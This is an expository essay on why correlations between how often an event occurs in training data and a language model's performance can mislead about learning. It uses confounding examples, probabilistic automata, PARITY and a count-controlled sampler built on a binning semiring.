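# Observational evidence about what language models learn: misleading conclusions and the assumptions behind them

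## What it means to say that a model has learned something

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each piece given the pieces before it, multiplied by the probability of stopping at the end. Developers train the model by running it over a very large collection of writing, the training corpus, and adjusting it step by step to raise the probability of whatever actually came next. During training, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and they can compare an early checkpoint with a late one to see what changed.

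Researchers want to know what a model has learned from its corpus and how much data it needed. They often choose many target events (the facts, sentence patterns or passages that the model may have learned), count how many times each occurs in the corpus, and check whether the counts correlate with the model's test results on those events. Such a correlation supports a conclusion about learning only under assumptions that researchers seldom state, and some of these are often false.

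Many interesting target events are rare. A minor painter's birthplace might appear four times in a corpus of billions of words, so a search that misses two of those mentions halves the count. Other events are structured, so a search has to match a pattern instead of a fixed string. One example is English sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb ("the keys that the man dropped are on the table"). The count of these sentences depends on the software used to identify them.

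### Three claims behind one score

A two-year-old points at a spoon and says "spoon". Her father might conclude that she can name spoons, that she can name them because the family says the word at every meal, or that "spoon" is an easy word for children. Each claim needs different evidence. To check that she can name spoons, he can show her a teaspoon and a picture of a ladle, and see whether she also says "spoon" to forks. These tests wouldn't show where she learned the word, which could have been from a picture book at nursery, or whether the word is easy, since a child may well master a hard word after hearing it a thousand times.

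People can draw three conclusions from a language model's test score. The first, about performance, is that the model handles the target event. The second, about cause, is that it does so because of the event's occurrences in its training data. The third, about learnability, is that this kind of model, trained in this way, comes to fit the event from a given amount of data. A sound test directly supports the conclusion about performance. The other two require information about what would have happened with different data, which a test of one finished model does not provide. A bad score is just as hard to interpret, because the corpus may have held too few examples, or the model may be of a kind that would have failed even with ten times as many.

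*Rewriting History* (2025) tested whether documents relevant to a fact cause a model to learn it, by adding such documents to the training data or removing them. The changes mostly had the expected effect, but adding documents did not guarantee learning, and removing them did not always prevent it. When a model still learned the fact after the removal, it presumably drew on something that the search for relevant documents had missed.

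### Seeing a count and setting it

Observational evidence comes from measuring models and corpora as they are, without changing the training data. Research on children's vocabulary shows how such evidence can mislead. *Does frequency count?* (Goodman, Dale and Li, 2008) compared the age at which children typically begin to say each of 562 words with how often parents use that word when talking to their children. Across all the words, children began saying the more frequent ones later, which, taken at face value, would mean that repetition delays learning. But within a single category, such as nouns, they began saying the more frequent words earlier.

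The likely explanation is that words like "the" and "of" are very common in speech but of little use to a one-year-old, while "ball" and "spoon" are less common but very useful. Word category is then a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause (how often parents say the word) and the outcome (when the child says it), and so makes the two correlate even if neither causes the other. Comparing nouns only with nouns removes this confounder, but not every confounder. For example, parents may say "spoon" more than "ladle" because their children handle spoons, and the handling may be what teaches the word.

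The comparison lacks exchangeability, the assumption that the groups compared would have had the same outcomes on average if they had been treated alike. Even if parents had said "of" and "spoon" equally often, we would not expect children to learn them at the same age. In *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a glossary for epidemiologists, Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) note that researchers usually cannot fully test such assumptions with statistics. Researchers have to defend them using what they know about the process they are studying.

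An intervention avoids this problem. Suppose a researcher picks forty words that a child has never heard and tosses a coin for each. The parents say the word ten times a day if the coin lands heads and once a day if it lands tails. The toss doesn't depend on whether a word is a noun or is easy to pronounce, so the two groups should be alike on average in every respect except how often the child hears them. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates why this works by considering what would happen if the groups were swapped. If the researcher's assistants mixed up the lists and gave the extra repetitions to the wrong group, the expected result would be the same, because a coin toss decided which words were in each group. With Goodman and colleagues' words, a swap would mean that children heard "spoon" all day and "the" hardly ever, and the result could be quite different.

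An intervention on a language model is a deliberate change to its training data or training process, made to see how the change affects the model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of an intervention relative to a training recipe, which includes everything the developer controls, such as the architecture, the data and the random seeds. The effect is the expected outcome under the altered recipe minus the expected outcome under the original one. Measuring it directly requires training the model at least twice, which is too expensive to do for every question about the largest models. Observational evidence is appealing because it requires no new training.

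*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) reports both observational and interventional evidence. For the observational part, its researchers counted short word sequences ending in the correct answers to test questions, in a sample of 25.7 billion tokens (word pieces) from the training data of OLMo-7B-0724. They then related the counts to how far the model's preference for the correct answers had shifted between an early and a late checkpoint. Low answer frequency was the strongest predictor, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation that the other predictors left over. For the intervention, they trained small models on synthetic text divided into eight invented "eras". They held the counts of tokens, entities and answers fixed, and changed only how the support for each answer was spread over the eras. The score they were investigating rose from 0.229 to 0.351, with an increase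 in all five repetitions. The overall counts could not have predicted this increase because they did not change.

Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two kinds of question. Let X be the occurrence count of a target event and Y the model's score on it. P(Y | X = 50) is the distribution of scores among models whose corpora happen to contain the event 50 times. P(Y | do(X = 50)) is the distribution that would result if someone set the count to 50. Formally, "do" replaces the process that normally produces X with a constant and leaves every other process unchanged.

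If a family said "stethoscope" 50 times last month, that suggests that one of the parents is a doctor and that there may be a real stethoscope in the house for the child to play with. But asking a family to say the word 50 times doesn't put a stethoscope in the house. Similarly, a corpus that happens to contain an event 50 times is unusual in other ways, such as its sources, its subjects, and the length of its texts, and each of those may affect the score.

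The two quantities can differ enough to reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an invented drug. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to the disease, and doctors prescribe the drug for a symptom that resistant people tend to show. As a result, 74% of the patients who take the drug are resistant, and only they survive it.

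### What observation alone cannot settle

No amount of observational data solves this problem. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any system of causes, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) summarizes the point as "correlation never implies causation absent assumptions".

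Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment and a recovery, and the same arithmetic works for words. Suppose that parents say half of all words often, that children learn half of all words by a certain age, and that the two are unrelated, so a quarter of words are frequent and learned, a quarter are frequent and not learned, and so on. These records could come from a world in which frequency has no effect on learning. They could also come from a world in which half the words are concrete and, independently, half are easy to pronounce. Children there learn every concrete word however often they hear it, but they learn an abstract word only if it is easy to pronounce and their parents say it often. The words parents say often are those that are both concrete and easy to pronounce, and those that are neither. Repetition would help children learn only the abstract, easy words,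 and parents don't say those often, so the records are the same as in the first world.

Then the parents start saying every word often. Children still learn half the words in the world where frequency has no effect, but they learn three quarters in the other. A researcher could not have worked out which world she was in by collecting more data on how parents talked before the change.

Observational data can still support the inference if the researcher adds suitable causal assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues themselves say that this is no proof that observation is useless. For example, a researcher who assumes that category is the only confounder between frequency and age of learning can compare frequent and infrequent words within each category and average the differences, weighting each category by its share of all words. Given enough words at each frequency in every category, that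 average is the effect of intervening on frequency. This conclusion is only as good as the assumption, which she cannot verify from the same records.

### Machines whose probabilities are known

Researchers rarely know all the confounders in ordinary text, and they do not know the true probability of the next word. Some therefore train models on strings from a probabilistic automaton, a machine that generates them by moving between a finite set of states with fixed probabilities.

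Consider a machine with two states, EVEN and ODD, that starts in EVEN. In EVEN, it writes "a" with probability 0.5 and stays there, or writes "b" with probability 0.5 and moves to ODD. In ODD, it writes "a" with probability 0.4 and stays there, writes "b" with probability 0.4 and returns to EVEN, or stops with probability 0.2. Each "b" switches the state, and the machine can stop only in ODD, so every finished string has an odd number of b's. The probability of the string "ab" is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. Theorists call the odd-or-even pattern PARITY. It is a clear example of a structured event because no particular string defines it, and adding a single "b" anywhere changes whether the number of b's is odd or even.

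A researcher who knows the machine can calculate exactly how far a trained model's probabilities are from the true ones, usually with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's. In EVEN the true probabilities are 0.5 for "a" and 0.5 for "b". If a model gives 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02, and if its probabilities are exactly right, the divergence is zero. Misplaced certainty increases the divergence sharply, and a model that gives zero probability to something the machine can do has an infinite divergence.

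Counting is also exact. In a machine like this one, each string corresponds to a single path through the states, so we can count how often an event occurred by following the paths, without relying on a parser that might miss some occurrences.

Confounding can remain even when counts and scores are exact. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes an automaton with two branches. One generates only a's, an easy pattern for a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models), and the other generates PARITY strings, which are hard for transformers in theory. A single probability determines which branch the automaton enters. Lowering the probability of the PARITY branch reduces the number of PARITY strings in the corpus, but it also changes the typical string length, because the branches produce strings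 of different lengths. If a model trained on that corpus then does badly on PARITY, it may have had too few examples, the shift in lengths may have hurt it, or PARITY may be hard for this architecture however many examples it gets. Only the last would be a finding about what transformers can readily learn.

An automaton lets a researcher separate these explanations because she controls how the corpus is generated and can set the number of occurrences. However, the resulting text is far from real language. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues acknowledge that applying their method to natural text would require approximate labels for the relevant events, and they present their architectures and automata as illustrations of a procedure. A reversal found with an automaton proves that correlations can mislead about learning even when every count is exact. Finding out how often this happens in English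 requires experiments on English.

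## The assumption that only the number of examples differs

Researchers who infer learning from counts usually reason like this:

1. Models trained on corpora with more occurrences of a target event do better on it (or worse).
2. Those corpora differ in nothing else that affects performance on the event.
3. Therefore the number of occurrences explains the difference in performance.

The first premise is a measurement that anyone with the corpora and the models can check. The conclusion follows from the two premises, apart from chance in the sampling, because a model's score cannot affect the corpus it was trained on. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, that only the number of examples differs. Taken literally, this is false of almost any two corpora, because extra occurrences of one event either lengthen the corpus or displace something else. A weaker premise would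 be enough, namely that any other differences between the corpora are unrelated to the number of examples. This is the exchangeability assumption again, applied to corpora instead of words.

Even the weaker version of this assumption fails whenever the process that generates the corpus determines both how often an event occurs and how hard it is to learn. That process is then a confounder, as word category was in Goodman and colleagues' vocabulary data.

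### The automaton as a common cause

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues represent the problem with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. A is the automaton, D the dataset of strings sampled from it, L the trained model and M the model's measured performance. The arrows are A → D, D → L, L → M and A → M. A directly affects M because M compares the model's probabilities with the automaton's, so the same model would score differently against a different automaton.

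The count is a property of D, and it can correlate with M for two reasons. More occurrences may train a better model, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. But the count is also evidence about which automaton produced the dataset, and some automata are harder to fit than others.

Let P be the set of all datasets with some chosen property, such as containing the target event exactly 50 times. The observed mean, E[M | D in P], is the average performance of models whose datasets happened to have the property. The interventional mean, E[M | do(D in P)], is what the average would be if someone drew automata in the usual way and then made each one produce a dataset with the property.

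For any single automaton a, both calculations use the same number, the average performance of models trained on datasets from a that have the property. They differ in how much weight each automaton gets. The interventional mean weights a by Pr(a), its ordinary probability of being the automaton drawn. The observed mean weights it by

Pr(a | D in P) = Pr(D in P | a) × Pr(a) / Pr(D in P).

The factor Pr(D in P | a) causes the problem. An automaton that yields 50 occurrences in one dataset out of ten gets a hundred times the weight of an equally common automaton that yields 50 in one dataset out of a thousand. Conditioning on the count therefore weights the sample toward automata that often produce that count, and the average reflects how hard those automata are.

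### An easy language joined to a hard one

When the easy branch of Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' two-branch automaton is the rare one, the training data contain few strings of a's, and a model may fit them poorly. A researcher who compares the two branches may then wrongly conclude that aa*, the language of one or more a's, is harder for a transformer than PARITY.

"Hard" here means hard to learn, not impossible to represent. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot compute PARITY and constructs a four-layer transformer that can, under realistic assumptions about its components. The impossibility proof relies on average sensitivity, which is the number of positions in a string where flipping the symbol changes the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. PARITY on strings of n symbols has average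 sensitivity n, because every flip changes the answer. The average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer can compute grows no faster than √n times a power of log n.

Deeper transformers do not have this limit, but training seldom finds weights that work. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute this to the shape of the space that training searches. If a transformer's output depends on every symbol of a long string, tiny changes to its weights turn it into a different and usually much less sensitive function. The weights that work are therefore isolated points, which become harder to find as the strings get longer. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep a running summary, learn PARITY easily.

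So the difficulty depends on the architecture and the strings, and the automaton's weights affect which strings it generates. The PARITY branch begins with a "b" and so starts in the ODD state. In an invented example, the machine stops with probability 0.1 in ODD, and writes "a" or "b" with equal probability in EVEN. If it writes "b" in ODD with probability 0.01, only one PARITY string in eleven ever reaches EVEN, and 500 such strings contain about 100 symbols written from EVEN. If that probability is 0.8, a string goes to EVEN eight times on average, and 500 strings contain about 8,000 such symbols.

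The corpus with few occurrences of EVEN is also easier. Of its strings that reach EVEN, ten in eleven do so only once, so a model can handle the state well by recognising the second "b". In the other corpus, the model has to keep track of whether the count is odd or even through many b's. The same weight determines both how often EVEN occurs and how hard it is to handle, so a researcher comparing corpora like these could find that a transformer handles EVEN worse the more often it occurred in the training data.

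### A helpful effect that looks harmful

The following numbers are invented too. Easy and hard automata are equally common. The target event appears either a few times or many times in each corpus, and a high count halves the model's error for both kinds of automaton. But easy automata produce a low count 90% of the time, while hard ones do so 10% of the time.

| | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
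| Error on easy automata | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Error on hard automata | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Easy automata's share of the observed corpora | 90% | 10% |
| Observed mean error | 0.17 | 0.365 |
| Mean error with the count set | 0.45 | 0.225 |

The observed mean error at the low count is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.17. At the high count it is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.365. A researcher would see error more than double as the number of examples increased. If she set the count herself, each kind of automaton would make up half of the corpora at both counts, and the mean error would fall from 0.45 to 0.225.

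The trend can reverse with a split less lopsided than 90 to 10. If the errors stay as in the table, and easy automata yield a low count with probability q and hard ones with probability 1 − q, the observed mean errors are 0.80 − 0.70q at the low count and 0.05 + 0.35q at the high one. The trend therefore reverses once q passes about 0.71. Between 0.5 and 0.71, the observed trend has the right direction but understates the benefit of more examples, an error that may be more common than a reversal and is harder to notice.

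Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found a reversal at low counts in models that they actually trained.

### What the criticised studies did

The same critics write that standard practice in this field does not account for such confounders, and they cite two earlier studies, each co-written by three of the six critics. In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) drew 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols, and sampled 20,000 strings from each. On every sample they trained recurrent networks and transformers of seven sizes, about 15,000 of each architecture in total. For each architecture, they then fitted a linear regression predicting the KL divergence between automaton and model from the automaton's properties and the network's size.

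They put all the predictors on a common scale, so each coefficient is the change in divergence that goes with an increase of one standard deviation. At average values of every predictor, the predicted divergence was 8.72 for recurrent networks and 13.5 for transformers. The main coefficients were these:

| Predictor | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4.10 | 2.99 |
| Expected string length | 3.21 | 11.70 |
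| Entropy | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Number of states | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Number of symbols | 0.22 (not significant) | 2.10 |
| Size of the network's hidden state | −0.63 | −2.76 |

Each state of the automaton has a list of scores for the possible next symbols. The automaton's rank is the smallest number of these lists from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. A network's hidden state is the list of numbers it uses to summarise the text so far. Borenstein and colleagues prove that a network cannot match an automaton exactly if the network's hidden state is shorter than the automaton's rank. The large positive coefficients for rank are consistent with this theorem.

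The regression estimates how badly a network will fit a new automaton drawn in the same way, and using it for this prediction requires no causal assumption. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025), the other study the critics cite, reports a similar type of finding, that languages are harder for both architectures when the few preceding symbols leave more uncertainty about the next one.

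Interpreting the coefficients as causal effects requires more care. The divergence adds up the error at every position in a string, so longer strings raise it even when the error per symbol stays the same. This may account for part of the 11.70. Every automaton also supplied the same number of strings, so at equal string length an automaton with sixteen states gives the network an eighth as many examples per state as one with two. The coefficient for the number of states therefore combines the difficulty of telling more states apart with the effect of having fewer examples of each.

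The researchers came close to running an experiment on rank. For each arrangement of states and transitions, they built up to eight automata that differed only in the rank of their scores. But changing the rank changes the transition probabilities, which affect the expected length and the entropy (how unpredictable the strings are). The regression holds length and entropy fixed, so its estimate of rank's effect, 4.10, leaves out any part that passes through them.

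Epidemiologists call this misreading the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which papers usually print their adjusted coefficients. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single regression applies one set of adjustments to all its variables, although the right set may differ from one variable to the next. Interpreting the negative coefficient for entropy requires similar caution. The entropy of an automaton's strings is roughly their expected length times the average uncertainty per symbol. With length held fixed, more entropy means each symbol is closer to random, and Borenstein and colleagues suggest that a truly random machine is trivial to imitate.

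None of this shows that they committed the fallacy about counts. They did not use occurrence counts as a predictor, and they leave the effect of training-set size to later work. The criticism applies to anyone who concludes from such results how many examples a particular state or transition requires.

### A threshold of 400 examples

In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks to imitate transducers, which are automata that read one string and write another. The networks tended either to learn a transducer completely or to fail outright. Success seemed to require each transition to be used in about 400 training examples, a number the researchers describe as a soft limit.

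They did not set this coverage directly. They sampled 2,800 transducers with between 10 and 100 states, collected 20,000 input–output pairs from each, and used 80% of them for training. With ten input symbols, a transducer with 10 states has up to 100 transitions and one with 100 states has up to 1,000. Each transducer had 16,000 training pairs regardless of its size, so coverage fell as the number of states grew. If the networks had failed on large transducers only because they lacked the capacity to represent so many states, a plot of accuracy against coverage could have shown a similar threshold.

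For transducers with 29 to 39 states, around the size at which accuracy dropped, they also considered samples of 40,000 pairs. Doubling the sample from a given machine changes the number of examples while keeping the machine the same. But it raises the coverage of every transition at once, so it cannot be used to determine how many examples any one transition needs.

Valvoda and colleagues' results suggest that 400 examples per transition is not a general requirement. When they enlarged the network's hidden layers from 200 to 300 dimensions, it succeeded at lower coverage. The network also almost perfectly learned SCAN, a well-known dataset that requires translating simple navigation commands into sequences of actions. Written as a transducer, SCAN has 7,728 states, so 20,000 pairs provide far fewer than 400 examples per transition. The researchers present SCAN as a counterexample to their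 finding. They point out that a very small grammar of another type generates the whole dataset, so the number of transitions exaggerates its complexity. The limit of 400 is best read as describing randomly drawn transducers and networks of one size.

### How far adjustment can go

One can correct for a confounder by measuring it and including it in the regression, much as one can compare words within each category. In the invented example, regressing error on count alone gives a coefficient of +0.195. Adding a variable for whether the automaton is easy or hard changes the coefficient for the count to −0.225, which is exactly the effect of setting the count.

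As *Principles of confounder selection* explains, this works if exchangeability holds among cases with the same values of the measured properties. In the example, knowing whether an automaton is easy or hard is enough because there is no other difference. Real automata don't come with that label, so their number of states, rank and expected length are used as proxies for difficulty. These can miss other sources of difficulty, such as how many b's a model typically has to keep track of.

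The data must also contain the necessary comparisons. Igelström and colleagues call this requirement positivity, meaning that every value of the supposed cause must be possible for every combination of the other variables. If the hard automata in the example had never produced a low count, the data would not include the 0.80, and the regression would have to extrapolate.

A regression can therefore predict difficulty as it stands, and it can adjust for whatever the researcher has measured. But the researcher needs an intervention or a defence of these assumptions to claim that the same automaton would have produced a better-fitting model if its corpus had contained more occurrences of the event.

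Because the automaton is the only common cause in the graph, a researcher could in principle avoid the problem of unmeasured properties by comparing corpora sampled from the same automaton. But ordinary sampling will rarely produce corpora whose counts differ enough for a useful comparison. An automaton that enters its PARITY branch with probability 0.1 produces 50 PARITY strings on average in a corpus of 500, and nearly three in four such corpora contain between 43 and 57. A corpus with 250 would be about thirty standard deviations above the average. Positivity technically holds, since the probability of such a corpus is not zero, but in practice random sampling will never produce one. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead use an algorithm that samples strings from a given automaton with the total count fixed in advance.

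## How to set the number of occurrences directly

Suppose a researcher wants to sample a corpus of K strings from a given automaton so that the target event occurs exactly N times in the corpus. The obvious method is rejection sampling, which means drawing corpora repeatedly and discarding any with the wrong count. The remaining corpora follow exactly the right distribution, because discarding the others doesn't change their relative probabilities. However, finding a corpus with the right count can take a long time.

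For example, a machine with a single state might write "a" with probability 0.3, write "b" with probability 0.5 and stop with probability 0.2. The target event is writing an "a". A corpus of 500 strings contains 750 a's on average. About one such corpus in 110 contains exactly 750, but fewer than one in 10⁴⁸ contains exactly 250. As Snæbjarnarson and colleagues point out, the chance of getting exactly the target count falls exponentially as the target moves away from the average.

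A more systematic alternative is to build, for each possible count, a second automaton that accepts only strings with that many events. This is combined with the original automaton, and the result is rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. This method does finish, but it repeats much of the same work for every count. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead do the calculation once for all counts.

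### A vector in place of each probability

Their tool is an algebraic object they call the binning semiring. A semiring is a set of things we can add and multiply under most of the familiar rules of arithmetic, without needing subtraction or division. The non-negative numbers are an example. We find the probability of a path through an automaton by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of a group of paths by adding the probabilities of the paths. Because these calculations use only addition and multiplication, they still make sense if we replace each probability with an element of another semiring.

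The elements of the binning semiring are vectors with slots numbered from 0 to R. Slot n holds the probability that goes with n events, except that slot R pools R events or more. For a target of N events, the researchers set R to N + 1, so that N keeps a slot of its own. With a target of two a's, the weights of the one-state machine become:

| Action | Probability | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Write "a" | 0.3 | (0, 0.3, 0, 0) |
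| Write "b" | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) |
| Stop | 0.2 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) |

Addition works slot by slot. Multiplication is a convolution: it multiplies every slot of one vector by every slot of the other and puts each product in the slot for the combined count. For n below R,

(v × u)ₙ = v₀uₙ + v₁uₙ₋₁ + … + vₙu₀,

and slot R collects every product vᵢuⱼ in which i + j is R or more. Multiplying the vectors for "a", "b" and stopping gives (0, 0.03, 0, 0), because the string "ab" has probability 0.03 and contains one event. The string "aaaa" has probability 0.00162, which ends up in the last slot.

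If we add up these vectors over all the strings the machine can write, each slot holds the total probability of the strings with that count. There are infinitely many strings, but the sum has a closed form, much like that of a geometric series. One step that doesn't end the string has the vector v = (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0), and the sum we need is 1 + v + v² + …, where "1" stands for (1, 0, 0, 0). Its slots are:

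- slot 0: 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2
- slot 1: 2 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.2
- slot 2: 2 × 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.72
- slot 3: 0.3 × 0.72/(1 − 0.8) = 1.08

The last slot has a different divisor because any further symbol, whether "a" or "b", leaves the count at three or more. Multiplying by the vector for stopping gives (0.4, 0.24, 0.144, 0.216). So 40% of strings contain no a's, 24% contain one, 14.4% contain two, and 21.6% contain at least three.

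For a machine with many states, the calculation produces one such vector per state. Each vector gives the distribution of the number of events between that state and the end of the string. To handle loops, the calculation uses Lehmann's algorithm, a standard method from 1977 for summing over all the paths between every pair of states.

### Counts first, then strings

The strings in a corpus are independent, so multiplying the start state's vector by itself K times gives the distribution of the corpus's total count. For two strings from the one-state machine, the probability of two a's in total is

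0.4 × 0.144 + 0.24 × 0.24 + 0.144 × 0.4 = 0.1728.

The sampler uses these vectors in two phases. It begins by deciding how many events each string will contain, one string after another. Let Z be the start state's vector, and suppose that the strings before string k have received m events between them. Then string k receives n events with probability

Zₙ × (Zᴷ⁻ᵏ)ₙ′ / (Zᴷ⁻ᵏ⁺¹)ₙ″, where n′ = N − m − n and n″ = N − m.

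The numerator is the probability that this string has n events and the later strings supply exactly what is still missing. In the example, the three products in the sum above all equal 0.0576, so the first string receives zero, one or two a's with probability 1/3 each, and the second string receives the rest. (The odds are equal because this machine's count probabilities fall by the same factor from each count to the next. Other machines would give unequal odds.)

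In the other phase, the sampler writes each string symbol by symbol and tracks how many events remain. It weights each action by the action's ordinary probability times the probability that the rest of the string will contain exactly the number of events still needed after that action. With two a's left to write, "a" has weight 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072, "b" has weight 0.5 × 0.144 = 0.072, and stopping has weight zero. The two symbols are therefore equally likely, as they are with one "a" left. Once no a's remain, "a" has weight zero, and "b" and stopping have weight 0.2 each.

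A string that must contain two a's is therefore generated as "aa" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1/8. Among all the strings with two a's that the original automaton generates, the share of "aa" is also 0.018/0.144 = 1/8. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues prove that the two probabilities agree in general. The sampler draws each string from the automaton's distribution, restricted to strings with the required count, so it produces each corpus with the same probability as rejection sampling would.

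The running time is proportional to (|Q|³ + K)N² + Kℓ, where |Q| is the number of states and ℓ is a limit on the length of the strings. Using a separate automaton for each count takes time proportional to |Q|³N⁴, and at N = 250 the extra factor of N² is 62,500. A fast Fourier transform would reduce N² to N log N, but very small probabilities would then round to zero, so the researchers work with logarithms and use the slower multiplication. Drawing a dataset typically takes minutes on one graphics processor. They report that their method is about a hundred times as fast as rejection sampling, which would not finish for targets far from the natural count.

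They also use a variant that fixes how many strings contain the event at least once and lets the total number of occurrences vary. If M of the K strings must contain the event, and m of the first k − 1 already do, then string k is chosen to contain it with probability (M − m)/(K − k + 1). This is the same as picking M of the K strings at random. The automaton's probabilities cancel out of the formula and affect only how the strings are generated. In the one-state machine, if a string must contain an "a", then "a" and "b" are equally likely until the first "a" appears, after which the machine returns to its usual probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

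### Length still varies with the count

Setting the count separately for each automaton removes the confounding by the choice of automaton. But for any single automaton, the sampler returns corpora that would have had that count anyway, so they still share whatever other properties such corpora tend to have.

One such property is length. In the one-state machine, a string with n a's has n + 1 places where b's can go: before the first "a", between each pair, and after the last. Each place holds one "b" on average, so the string's expected length is n + (n + 1), or 2n + 1. Setting the number of a's in a corpus of 500 strings therefore changes a good deal besides the a's:

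| Number of a's set | Expected number of b's | Expected average length | Share of symbols that are "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 750 | 1,250 | 4 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 2,500 | 9 | 44% |

The at-least-once variant has the same side effect. The average length is six symbols for strings that must contain an "a" and one symbol for strings that cannot. If the number of strings with an "a" rises from 100 to 400, the expected size of the corpus rises from 1,000 symbols to 2,500.

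The amount of text that comes with each event also depends on the automaton. A machine that writes "a" with probability 0.12, writes "b" with 0.8 and stops with 0.08 has the same count vector as the original one, but its strings with n a's have an expected length of 5n + 4. Each extra "a" adds five symbols to the expected length, instead of two as in the original machine. An average over many automata at a fixed count combines these different amounts of extra text.

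Snæbjarnarson and colleagues sometimes describe their method more strongly than this allows. In their introduction, they write of "decoupling the count from the rest of the corpus's properties", and in a summary for lay readers they say that they control how often a pattern appears "without changing anything else about it". The one-state machine is a counterexample to both statements if we take them literally. They are more careful in their formal definition, where they correctly state that the method enforces a property of the dataset while preserving the original distribution of automata.

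The difference matters for their own two-branch automaton, where a shift in string lengths could be one reason for a bad score on PARITY. Suppose PARITY strings average ten symbols and the others average two. Raising the number of PARITY strings from 50 to 250 in a corpus of 500 then raises the average length from 2.8 to 6, even though the automaton's probabilities stay the same. Setting the count therefore doesn't rule out string length as a reason for the bad score.

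It is hard to predict which way this would bias the results. A corpus with few a's consists of very short strings, so a model trained on it would see few examples of later positions. The test measures the model's fit to the automaton's ordinary strings, which average four symbols, so this lack of examples would make a's look more helpful than they are. But longer strings might also be harder to learn from, which would bias the results the other way. The large coefficient for length in Borenstein and colleagues' regression can't settle this, because their test strings varied in length along with the training strings.

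A further complication is that, at each position in a training string, the researchers fit the model to the automaton's full set of probabilities for the next symbol, instead of only to the symbol that came next. This avoids a bias in the corpus with 100 a's, where "a" makes up only about 8% of the machine's choices (counting each stop as a choice) and ordinary training would push the model towards that figure instead of the true 30%. But a position where the machine wrote "b" then provides as much information about the probability of "a" as one where it wrote "a". Going from 100 a's to 2,000 raises the expected number of positions from 1,200 to 5,000, and in this machine the extra positions could account for most of any improvement. The problem is smaller when the event is leaving a particular state, because the model receives that state's probabilities once per departure. The count is then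 close to a direct measure of how much training the model gets on the state.

Whether the change in length is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. A total count is an aggregate that can be set in many ways: two a's can go in one string or in two, with any number of b's around them. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that the effect of setting an aggregate is not well defined until one specifies how its components change, a problem that Spirtes and Scheines called ambiguity in 2004. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' sampler specifies this by using the automaton's own conditional distribution. Their method therefore estimates how performance would change if the corpus had more events together with whatever this automaton usually produces alongside them. A researcher who wants the effect of the events alone has to control more than the count.

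### Fixing the length as well

Other samplers already control length. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues consider the closest earlier work to theirs to be the benchmark that van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) introduced in *MLRegTest*, which restricts the length of strings but not the number of events in them. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) used the binning semiring to control length. They counted every symbol as an event, so that the slots index length, and sampled strings of up to 500 symbols.

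The two uses can be combined. Butoi and colleagues note that if infinite sums like the one for loops are well defined in a semiring, they are also well defined in the binning semiring built on top of it. A researcher could therefore nest the vectors, with each slot for a count holding a vector indexed by length. They could then use the same list of 500 string lengths at every target count and draw each string given both its length and its count. This would take much more computation, since multiplying two nested vectors directly takes on the order of N²L² operations for strings of up to L symbols, compared with N² for the count alone.

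Bodini and Ponty (2010), in *Multi-dimensional Boltzmann Sampling of Languages*, study the closely related problem of generating words with a chosen length and a chosen number of each letter. They note that an earlier exact algorithm for regular languages, the kind that finite automata define, takes time proportional to nᵏ for words of length n over k letters. Their own method adjusts the letters' weights until the average word has the right composition, then rejects words that miss the target. Under certain conditions on the grammar, it takes time proportional to n if the length may be off by a small percentage and each letter's count by an amount on the order of √n. It samples uniformly from the words that fit, so it would need adapting for an automaton, which makes some of those words more likely than others. But an experiment on learning could probably tolerate small deviations in length,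 which suggests that approximate control would take much less computation than nested vectors.

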